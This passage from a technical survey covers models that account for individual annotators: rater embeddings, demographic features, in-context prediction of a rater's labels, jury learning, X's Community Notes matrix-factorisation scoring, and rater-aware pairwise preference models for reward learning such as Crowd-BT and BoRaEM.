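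AART pays for this robustness with a simpler picture of the rater. If the final layer is linear, then

$$W\big(h(x_i) + e_j\big) = W h(x_i) + W e_j,$$

and the second term is the same for every text. The vector can make Ben stricter in general, but it can't make him stricter about sport in particular. Separate heads can represent that, and so can the vectors of Deng and colleagues, because they enter before the first layer and every later layer can combine them with the words.

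The vectors can also come from a separate model. *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) borrows a method from recommender systems that finds topics in the comments and describes each rater by ten numbers, one for their reaction to each topic. Its classifier averages the vectors of the raters who judged an item and predicts their joint label. On a set of Reddit posts with six raters, it detected misogyny with an F1 of 0.693, against 0.663 for BERT and 0.664 for the same classifier with vectors learned from scratch. On a larger set with 20 raters, it barely beat BERT (0.762 against 0.760), while the version with vectors learned from scratch scored 0.648.

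### What the vector has learned

A rater vector may improve predictions because it captures the rater's taste, or because it reflects how they use the scale or which items they got. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (Gantt, Kane and White, 2020) tests whether raters differ in more than scale use. It compares a model in which each rater has only a few constants that shift the prediction by the same amount for every item (random intercepts) with one in which each rater has their own prediction head (random slopes), so raters can respond to different features of the text. Both models use partial pooling, like the hierarchical Dawid-Skene model.

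The raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Gantt and colleagues rescaled the results so that 1 is the best possible score without knowing who the rater was. When raters answered on a sliding scale, a model that ignored them scored 0.35, one with a constant for each rater scored 1.53, and one with a separate head for each rater scored 1.42. With three fixed labels, the same models scored 1.00, 1.15 and 1.17, and the difference between constants and heads was not significant. Knowing a rater's habits therefore helped more than knowing the exact average answer, but modelling how each rater read the sentences brought no clear further gain. However, the sentences were built from templates such as "Someone thought that something happened", which leave little room for taste compared with toxic comments or jokes.

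Scale use also seems to explain most of the gain on sentiment in the results of Deng and colleagues. Their annotation embedding is an average over the rater's labels, so it equals

$$u_j = \sum_l p_{jl}\, v_l,$$

where $p_{jl}$ is the share of rater $j$'s labels that are $l$, and $v_l$ is the vector for that label. The only thing it contains about the rater is how often they use each label. Yet on sentiment it raised accuracy from 47.1% to 62.9%, and the annotator embedding added less than two points to that. Gordon and colleagues likewise cite a toxicity model whose individual predictions became far more accurate with a single offset for each rater.

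With two labels, the formula always places $u_j$ on a straight line between the two label vectors, at a point fixed by the share of tweets the rater called offensive. This also casts doubt on one of Deng and colleagues' interpretations. They plotted the annotation embeddings for the offensive tweets, which concerned Black Lives Matter, an election and Covid-19, and found the raters spread along a spectrum. They suggested that it might reflect political beliefs. Political beliefs may influence the share of tweets a rater calls offensive, but so do the rater's general strictness and which tweets they happened to receive.

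Mokhberian and colleagues tested whether their vectors capture how close a rater is to the majority. They added 16 artificial raters to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did. After training, the two sets had clearly separate vectors, and the vectors of real raters who often agreed with the majority had moved away from those of raters who seldom did. But the contrastive loss directly rewards this separation, so the result doesn't show that closeness to the majority is what helps predict labels. The vectors also can't distinguish a careless rater from a thoughtful dissenter, as Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge.

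In the worst case, a rater's vector mainly reflects how much they labelled. Yin and colleagues also tried using raw labelling records as vectors, with 1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for items the rater never saw. In the set with 20 raters, three people had done almost 35% of the labelling. Their vectors lay far apart, while the other 17 clustered together because they were mostly zeros.

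The joke comparison, in which raters said which of two texts was funnier, is probably the best evidence of taste in these experiments. Scale use can't explain much there beyond a habit of declaring ties or favouring the first text. The annotation embedding, which captures such habits, added 2.5 points, and the annotator embedding added 3.9. A developer can run the same check on any dataset by fitting a model with one constant per rater and label. Any gain from a full rater embedding over that model reflects more than scale use, though it may still reflect a bias rather than a defensible preference.

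### New raters and demographics

A learned vector doesn't help predict the labels of a rater who has none in the training data. Deng and colleagues tested this by using different raters in the training and test sets. On sentiment, accuracy was 43.9% with the text alone and between 37.0% and 40.8% with the embeddings. On the other four tasks, the embeddings lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 points. In the experiment by Gantt and colleagues, the constants that had scored 1.53 on the sliding scale scored 0.20 for new raters, while the model that ignored raters scored 0.31.

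Age, gender and education are available even for new raters. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) first tested whether such information helps with known raters, and found no significant difference for any group defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The researchers took the model with one head per rater and added a layer for each demographic group between the shared network and the heads. They used data from 5,002 people who had each rated about 22 comments for toxicity. For women, F1 was 0.622 without the group layers, 0.623 with them, and 0.624 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

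The paper's title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Women may on average rate a comment as more toxic than men do, even when most of the variation in ratings is within each gender. Once a model has been trained on a person's own labels, the group average adds little information.

New raters have no such labels, so demographics are more likely to help with them. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with a much larger language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned the model on the text alone, or on the text preceded by a line giving the rater's ID, demographics, or both. For known raters, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For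 new raters, none of these additions gave much better predictions than the text alone.

Demographics helped with known raters but not with new ones. The 2025 study explains that the model used rare demographic profiles as a substitute for rater IDs and learned little about how demographic groups differ. Demographics helped most with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and brought no consistent gain for people who shared a common combination. Using profiles as IDs is also a privacy problem.

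Writing the rater's ID into the text worked well for Llama, even on the sentiment data, where it had earlier hurt BERT. The difference may be due to Llama's larger size or to tuning the learning rate separately for each input format.

Some evidence suggests that demographics can help. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEM-MoE, a network with many small subnetworks, called experts. For each prediction, it chooses two or three experts based on the text, the rater's vector and the rater's demographics. On a large toxicity dataset, it had the smallest error for every demographic group, ahead of jury learning, Deng and colleagues' embeddings and a fine-tuned Llama. Only 40% of the raters appeared in both the training and test data, so demographics may have helped it predict labels from new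 raters. On ratings of chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little, Llama did best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demographics, because DEM-MoE also has a vector for each rater and a different architecture from the other models.

### Past labels in the prompt

A language model can also learn about a rater from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The prompt contains some items with the rater's labels, followed by a new item for which the model predicts the rater's label. Entrants used this approach successfully in the second task of the *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* competition, which was to predict each rater's own label. The table shows the top three teams' errors. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which use graded scales, the error is the average distance from the rater's score as a share of the scale. For the other two, it is the share of wrong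 labels.

| System | Sarcasm (872 raters) | Irony (506 raters) | Paraphrase (4 raters) | Sentence inference (4 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, combined in-context learning with training. The team first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which people disagree, then fine-tuned it on each competition dataset. Each prompt included as many of the rater's past labels as would fit. By removing parts of the system, the team found that the past labels brought large gains on all the competition datasets. Demographics made a negligible difference, and the initial training helped only with irony.

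The third-placed team, twinhter, fine-tuned BERT on pairs of a text and a rater, and ranked first on both datasets that had four raters. Those raters had written explanations for their labels, and the top three teams all used these explanations. Few datasets include them, so results on these two may not carry over to others. On irony, only Opt-ICL beat a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label by a statistically significant margin, and the gain was just 2.7 percentage points.

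*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which involved no training and instead showed GPT-4o ten of the rater's past labels. The team tried choosing labels from the items most similar to the new one, and choosing a sample with the same mix of labels as the rater's whole record. The choice of method changed GPT-4o's errors by no more than 0.01 on any dataset, so it mattered much less than having the examples.

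The models' predictions reproduced how individual raters used the scale. On the paraphrase scale, which runs from −5 to 5, one rater used 0 far more than the others, even for pairs of unrelated questions. The models predicted this pattern and never predicted 0 for the two raters who rarely used it. The models were worse at predicting disagreement about meaning. In one exchange, someone recalls the days of silver rupees and gets the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic, but the models tended to predict unanimous agreement on items like this, which look straightforward.

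The competition did not officially test new raters, because every rater in its test data also appeared in the training data. DeMeVa's result is still encouraging for new raters, because GPT-4o was not trained on these people's labels and was given only ten examples from each. A new user could presumably label ten items and get personal predictions immediately, whereas a rater embedding would need further training. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may do better.

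### Which rater to predict for at deployment

A moderation system has to make one decision about a comment without input from the people who labelled the training data, so the developer has to decide whose judgement to predict. Predicting the judgements of many raters takes less compute with models that can process the text once and reuse the result for every rater.

| Architecture | How raters can differ | Work needed to predict every rater's label |
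|---|---|---|
| One head per rater | in how they weigh the text's features | one pass through the shared network |
| AART | by a constant for each label | one pass through the shared network |
| Embeddings of Deng and colleagues | in any way the network can represent | one full pass per rater |
| Past labels in the prompt | in any way the examples reveal | one call to the language model per rater |

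Averaging all the raters' vectors and making one prediction takes the least computation. But the prediction for an average rater can differ from the average of the raters' predictions. Suppose the text alone gives log-odds of −0.5 that a comment is toxic. One very strict rater adds 5 to that, and two lenient raters each subtract 1. The average shift is 1, so the average rater has log-odds of 0.5 and a 62% chance of calling the comment toxic. The three individual raters have chances of 99%, 18% and 18%, which average 45%, and a vote would go two to one against "toxic". The strict rater shifts the average vector much more than a single vote could. The difference matters less when raters are more alike. Gantt and colleagues tried both methods for new raters and got the same results.

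**Averaged predictions.** The second option is to predict every rater's label and then average or vote, as Mostafazadeh Davani's team did. A wide spread in the predictions suggests the vote may be wrong. On the Gab posts, the variance between the heads averaged 0.049 when the vote was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, with a maximum possible value of 0.25. A platform could send high-variance comments to a human moderator. But the vote still reflects whoever labeled the training data, and a head trained on very few labels counts as much as any other.

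**A chosen panel.** Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose whose predictions count. In jury learning, a network predicts every rater's score from the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four racial groups. For each comment, the system:

1. draws raters at random from the training data to fill the seats
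2. predicts each juror's score and averages the scores
3. repeats this with many juries of the same composition
4. takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a decision. A developer can set different juries for different subjects, such as more religious jurors for comments about religion. Because the system predicts each individual's label, its predictions can differ between members of the same group.

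On toxicity scores, the network's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same score for every rater. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original pool of raters, and they changed the classification of 14% of comments.

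Those figures show that the choice of raters has practical consequences, but a jury can only include people who labelled the data. The 2023 study of demographic layers used a sample of the same toxicity dataset, and 23 of its 5,002 raters were non-binary. If their share is similar in the whole dataset, multiplying it by 31.5 would give them one or two seats on a jury of twelve. The same few people would then fill those seats repeatedly, and the model would predict their votes from only about twenty labels per person.

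## How Community Notes separates rater viewpoint from note quality

Community Notes is the crowd fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. This approach, known as bridging, relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, whereas jury learning lets a developer decide whose judgement counts.

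X fits a rater-aware model to the ratings to find out which raters usually disagree with each other. The company publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and reproduced X's status for 99.7% of notes.

### The formula and the threshold

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the model under the programme's original name. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$ is

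$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency (severity with the sign reversed), and the note intercept $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint $f_u$, in effect a one-dimensional rater embedding, by the note's viewpoint $f_n$. The predicted rating goes up if the two have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The model has no information about anyone's politics. It uses matrix factorisation to place raters and notes on whatever line best explains the disagreements.

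X has to make one decision for everybody, so it uses only the note intercept and ignores the other terms, which depend on who rated the note. A recommender system would use the whole prediction to show each user the notes they are likely to approve of. In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 is "helpful" and appears under the post, one at −0.08 or below is "not helpful", and anything in between needs more ratings.

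Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters have a leniency of zero, and their viewpoints are either 1 or −1. Two notes get ten ratings each, with the same average:

| | Raters at 1 | Raters at −1 | Average rating | Note viewpoint | Note intercept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 "helpful" | 2 "not helpful" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | needs more ratings |
| Note B | 3 "helpful", 2 "somewhat helpful" | 3 "helpful", 2 "somewhat helpful" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.49 | helpful |

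Note A's average is high because eight of its ten raters are on the side that supports it. The model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for them and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the other two, which fits all ten ratings. In this example, the intercept is roughly the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the overall mean, so it doesn't depend on how many raters each side has. If 17 supporters and three opponents had rated Note A, the intercept would still be 0.20, even though 85% of the ratings would be positive, enough to pass X's earlier 84% threshold.

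A note can meet the threshold without approval from both sides. With an overall mean of 0.3, an intercept of 0.40 requires a midpoint of about 0.70. If everyone on one side finds the note helpful, it can reach that midpoint with an average rating of only 0.40 from the other side.

### Why intercepts carry the larger penalty

The model is fitted by gradient descent on the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large parameters:

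$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\Big(\mu^2 + \sum_u i_u^2 + \sum_n i_n^2\Big) + 0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2 + \sum_n f_n^2\Big).$$

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. If ten raters with a viewpoint of 1 all say "helpful", their ratings determine that $i_n + f_n$ is about 0.7, but not how to divide it. The total penalty is smallest when $f_n$ is five times $i_n$, which gives an intercept of 0.12. If the two penalties were swapped, the intercept would be 0.58 and X would publish the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose the stricter setting because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

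The 2022 procedure fits the model twice:

1. Drop notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Fit the model and give each note a provisional label.
3. Drop raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, and raters who had written too many unhelpful notes.
4. Fit the model again to the remaining ratings and apply the thresholds.

Step 3 removed about half of the raters. X has since added more models and checks, including separate models for topics and groups of users, and a rule that a note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026, *Two Fault Lines*).

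### What the first evaluation found

Wojcik and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter (now X), surveyed Twitter users, showing some a potentially misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note. The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and tested 38 notes. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%, no better than the average for all the notes tested.

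The researchers used the December survey to select their algorithm, so the 41% reduction is probably an overestimate. In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 people, which used a new set of notes, the reduction was 26%. That survey didn't include the old rule, so it can't show how much of the effect came from bridging. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

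X switched from the old rule to bridging on 28 February 2022. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten independent people to judge 160 notes, half from before the switch and half from after. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.155$). There is good evidence that the notes inform readers, but weaker evidence that bridging selects better notes than a vote would.

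### When agreement is a poor sign of quality

The model measures helpfulness by what raters of all viewpoints agree on. If both sides like a well-written but false note, their shared mistake raises the note's intercept. This doesn't seem to happen often. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some domains.

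Accurate notes that only one side accepts are a bigger problem. Suppose Note A accurately corrects a false claim about an election, but the claim's supporters reject it. Its ratings then look just like those of a partisan attack, and it gets the same intercept of 0.20. Stewart and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. The last two topics may attract worse notes, but raters also disagree much more about them.

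Many notes fail to appear because they get too few ratings, not because raters disagree. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of helpful notes when all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes. With sparse ratings, which are closer to real conditions, it suppressed more than 40%. The simulated notes had a true helpfulness separate from their viewpoint, so the model failed for lack of data even though its main assumption held. Small coordinated groups of raters can also influence which notes appear.

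Real notes show the same effect of scarce ratings. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%.

### Raters who look neutral

A rater with few ratings gives the model little evidence of a viewpoint, so the penalty keeps $f_u$ close to zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model then treats newcomers as politically neutral, and that approval from neutral raters helps a note most.

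The earlier example shows how much this can matter. If all of a note's raters have the same viewpoint $f_u$ and all say "helpful", its intercept is approximately

$$i_n \approx \frac{0.7}{1 + 5f_u^2}.$$

When ten raters have a known viewpoint of 1, the model gives the note an intercept of 0.12. If the same ten people are new and the model places them at 0.2, the intercept is 0.58, and the note passes with support from only one side. The minimum of ten ratings per rater reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because ratings of uncontroversial notes reveal little about a person's viewpoint.

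Andreou and Sirivianos found signs of this pull towards zero in the real data. Across all 1.07 million raters, viewpoints formed a single peak around neutral, but among the roughly 600,000 with at least 50 ratings, they formed two separate groups. Many raters in the middle are therefore probably people with too few ratings for the model to estimate their views, rather than moderates. Without the penalty, though, their estimated viewpoints would be mostly noise.

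### Disagreement along a second line

Two people can vote for the same party and still differ in how far they trust health agencies or official statistics. A single viewpoint number can't represent party and trust separately. Wojcik and colleagues used only one number because their dataset was small and a second barely improved prediction (the error fell from 0.076 to 0.073). Goyal and colleagues also defend using one, noting that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congress votes.

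Andreou and Sirivianos studied the question with far more data. They fitted the model to 55.7 million ratings with different numbers of viewpoint axes, then predicted ratings they had held back. The typical error was 0.3085 with one axis, 0.2899 with two, and 0.2892 with three. The second axis therefore captures real structure in the ratings, while the third adds very little.

Andreou and Sirivianos also checked that the second axis describes raters and not just certain topics. They estimated each rater's position on both axes from eight topics, then predicted the same people's ratings of notes about Covid and Ukraine. Adding the second axis lowered the error from 0.335 to 0.271 on Covid and from 0.352 to 0.282 on Ukraine. They interpret this axis as trust in institutions, because those two topics lie furthest out on it. That label is uncertain because they had no direct measure of trust,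 part of the axis may reflect region or language, and the second axis from the eight topics matched the one from the full data only weakly.

The full data contained 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters on the first axis, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most on it. Adding the second axis to the model would not get the second group published, because these notes have low intercepts in both the one-axis and two-axis models. If people at one end of an axis reject a note, its rating at the midpoint is low whether or not the model includes that axis.

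A two-axis model would distinguish a note that raters at one end of the second axis strongly support from one that everybody finds mediocre. X would still have to decide how to use that information. It would publish fewer notes than it does now if it required agreement on both axes, and more if it accepted agreement on either one.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

X keeps updating its estimates as ratings come in, so a published note can lose its status. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings from the end of 2022 to mid-2024. Of these notes, 43,782 (10%) appeared publicly, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about health or politics, and less likely if it was about science or the economy.

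Chuai and colleagues found that ratings arrived 39% faster immediately after a note appeared, and 90% faster for notes that later disappeared. After publication, ratings became more positive among raters whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author, and more negative among raters whose past ratings tended to be the opposite. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposing raters' post-publication ratings, estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

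Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. The rerun is weak evidence for this, since removing a note's critics will usually raise its score whether or not the critics are right. The critics' turn against notes citing high-quality sources is stronger evidence, although a note can misread a good source. Chance must also play a part, because X publishes a note when its estimate crosses 0.40. Notes whose early estimates were too high are therefore overrepresented among those published, and some would fall back even if nobody's behaviour changed.

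### What the system rewards raters for

In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that goes up when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and down when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this gives people a reason to predict the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. In their model, a contributor reports

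$$a = w\,r + (1-w)\,m,$$

where $r$ is the contributor's honest rating, $m$ is the expected outcome, and $w$ is the weight on honesty, which falls as a note becomes more controversial. If someone thinks a note is unhelpful (0) but expects it to pass (1), a weight of 0.6 produces a report of 0.4. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that matrix factorisation recovers the true helpfulness from enough honest ratings, but conformity biases the estimate.

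After Rating Impact began, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were on average closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and the match in viewpoint ($f_u f_n$) fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of annotated tweets that were about controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. But X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, so Rating Impact may not explain all of these changes.

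A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people are judging notes more on their merits. Bertani and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that contributors became less divided into two camps in the months after X introduced bridging. Rating Impact can't explain most of that change, which came before the score was introduced. Ratings alone don't show whether a person who stops voting with their side has become fairer or more cautious. However, after Rating Impact began, raters on the minority side moved away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, which suggests caution.

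### Giving better raters more weight

Once the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint, every rater has the same influence on a note's intercept. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting each rater by the inverse of the model's mean squared error on that rater's ratings. A consistent dissenter would keep their influence because the model can predict their ratings. In tests on ratings from the following week, this weighting lowered the average error by 5.7%.

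Goyal and colleagues considered this kind of weighting and rejected it because it gives more weight to raters who are easy to predict, such as those who always vote with their side. If the average squared prediction error is 0.02 for a partisan and 0.10 for a thoughtful rater with mixed views, the partisan gets five times the weight. In the real data, raters with more extreme viewpoints got much higher weights. How well a weighting scheme predicts ratings is therefore a poor test of whether it finds better notes.

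Their own method gives each rater a quality sensitivity $\rho_u$, which is never negative and measures how strongly the person's ratings follow a note's helpfulness after the model has removed leniency and viewpoint:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n.$$

A strict partisan has a $\rho_u$ close to zero, because viewpoint explains all of their ratings. Someone who rates every note "helpful" also gets a low value. The original model is the special case where $\rho_u$ is 1 for everyone.

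Goyal and colleagues fitted this model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. To check whether sensitivity is a stable trait, they split each rater's record in half and estimated sensitivity separately from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50, so the estimates are least reliable for newcomers. Most weights stayed close to 1, and only the lowest-weighted 1% of raters had less than about half the normal influence.

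On heavily rated notes, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the original to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to each model's own later estimate. Faster decisions would be valuable because most people see a post in its first hours. But a model's estimates can stabilise quickly and still be wrong, so Goyal and colleagues also simulated ratings of notes whose helpfulness was known. With 30% bad raters, the new model's error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the original. This test favoured the new model because the simulated raters followed its formula.

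Even if $\rho_u$ works as intended, it measures how much a rater agrees with other raters after accounting for viewpoint, so a specialist who spots an error that both political camps miss would lose influence.

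## Rater-aware reward learning from pairwise preferences

Community Notes has to correct for lenient raters because each rating concerns a single note. Leniency cancels out in a comparison between two answers, because a strict rater who thinks less of both by the same amount still prefers the same one. The Bradley-Terry model has this property, since the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons can therefore identify only reward gaps. But raters still differ in how well they tell good answers from bad ones, and in which irrelevant features sway them.

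The model also has no separate difficulty parameter, so a pair is hard only if the two answers have similar rewards. A rater picks the better answer 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. This assumption works better for two mediocre poems than for two long proofs, one of which contains a fatal error that most raters miss. The proofs differ greatly in quality, but the votes are split, so the model will assign them similar rewards.

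### A multiplier or a flip probability

There are two common ways to add the rater. The Boltzmann-rational model multiplies the reward gap by a number $\beta_j$ for each rater:

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j (r_A - r_B)\big).$$

A rater with $\beta_j = 1$ follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with $\beta_j = 0$ chooses at random, and one with $\beta_j = -1$ tends to choose the worse answer. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model, instead assumes that the rater judges as in the Bradley-Terry model but reports the opposite choice with probability $1 - q_j$:

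$$p(A \succ B) = q_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1 - q_j)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

Both can describe careful, random and reversed raters. They're difficult to tell apart on moderately hard pairs but differ on easy ones. The table compares a rater with a multiplier of 0.5 and one with a 15% chance of flipping. The last two columns show how strongly one vote for the worse answer pushes the estimated gap down during training.

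| Reward gap | Picks the better answer (multiplier) | Picks the better answer (flip) | Push from a wrong vote (multiplier) | Push from a wrong vote (flip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 66% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 82% | 82% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 95% | 85% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 99% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

In the multiplier model, a rater's error rate approaches zero as the gap between the two answers grows, but in the flip model the rater is right at most 85% of the time, however obvious the answer is. If a rater misclicks on a pair where one answer is plainly nonsense, the flip model mostly discounts the vote, while the multiplier model treats it as strong evidence that the nonsense isn't so bad.

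The better choice depends on why raters err. A multiplier suits raters who have trouble seeing small differences but never miss a big one, while a flip probability suits those who see the differences but sometimes press the wrong button. A developer can check the pairs on which nearly all the other raters agree. If a rater still dissents on 10% or 15% of those, the data have an error floor that a multiplier can't reproduce.

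### Biases that favour particular answers

Neither formula can represent a rater who prefers whichever answer is on the left or is longer. FactorBT (2019) handles such raters by replacing the flip with a second way of choosing. With some probability, the rater compares the answers on quality. Otherwise, the choice depends only on features that should be irrelevant, such as position on the screen, and the model learns how much weight each rater gives to each feature.

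Suppose Ben judges quality 70% of the time and otherwise picks the left-hand answer 90% of the time. If the answers are equally good, he picks the left-hand one with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. If the right-hand answer is better by 3, he still picks the left-hand one 30% of the time. FactorBT therefore has an error floor too, but only when the irrelevant features favor the worse answer.

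BARP (Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons, 2024) adds the bias to the reward gap:

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + \theta_j (g_A - g_B)\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 if an item belongs to a given group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_j$ is the rater's bias towards that group. If the group is long answers and Ben's bias is 1, he picks the long answer 73% of the time when quality is equal, 12% of the time when the short one is better by 3, and less than 1% of the time when it's better by 6. The bias cancels when both answers are long.

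BARP can't fully separate rater bias from reward, because adding 1 to every rater's bias toward long answers and subtracting 1 from the reward of every long answer changes no prediction. The comparisons can show that Ben favours long answers more than Ana does, but not whether the raters as a group favour them too much or long answers really are better. Distinguishing these two cases requires something beyond the comparisons, such as a prior that keeps the average bias near zero.

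### Fitting the multiplier with BoRaEM

The multiplier model is awkward to fit because rewards and multipliers appear as a product inside a logistic function. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced BoRaEM, which uses EM to break the problem into steps with exact solutions. The hidden quantity is a mathematical device called a Pólya-Gamma variable, attached to each comparison, rather than a true label as in the Dawid-Skene model. If the values of these variables were known, the log-likelihood would be quadratic.

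1. Start with a reward of 0 for every item and a multiplier of 0.8 for every rater.
2. For each comparison, compute $\eta = \beta_j (r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ and the expected value of the hidden variable, $\kappa = \tanh(\eta/2)/(2\eta)$. This is 0.25 when $\eta$ is zero and shrinks as the predicted result becomes more certain in either direction.
3. Holding the $\kappa$ values fixed, alternate between updating the rewards and updating the multipliers. The reward update solves a system of linear equations. The update for a multiplier, before regularisation, is

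$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2 \sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the current reward of the winner minus that of the loser in the rater's $i$th comparison.

4. Shift the rewards to an average of zero, rescale them to a standard size, and rescale the multipliers to match.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving.

If a rater makes ten comparisons between items two points apart and chooses the better item eight times, the sum of the $d_i$ is 8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12. With a current multiplier of 0.8, each $\kappa$ is about 0.21, so the new multiplier is 12 / 16.6 = 0.72. Further rounds lower it to 0.69, the value at which the model predicts eight correct choices out of ten. Five correct choices would give a multiplier of 0. Two would give a negative multiplier, so the model would treat each of the rater's votes as evidence for the item they rejected.

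The software also adds a prior centred on zero, which lowers 0.72 to 0.65. When a rater has little data, BoRaEM pulls the rater's estimate towards random choice, whereas hierarchical versions of Dawid-Skene pull it towards the average rater.

Shejole and colleagues prove that every local optimum in step 3 is close to the best one, but only under tight conditions. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so no rater has more than a 55% chance of picking the better item. The rewards in the experiments were much more spread out, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method worked in them.

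The main test used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 online workers judged which of two faces was older. The true ages are known, so the researchers could count how many pairs the estimated scores put in the right order. Plain Bradley-Terry got 79.01% right and BoRaEM 79.21%, and the five other models with rater parameters fell in between. The small differences are unsurprising, because the dataset's creators had removed workers who failed check questions with large age gaps, and each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, enough for most individual errors to average out.

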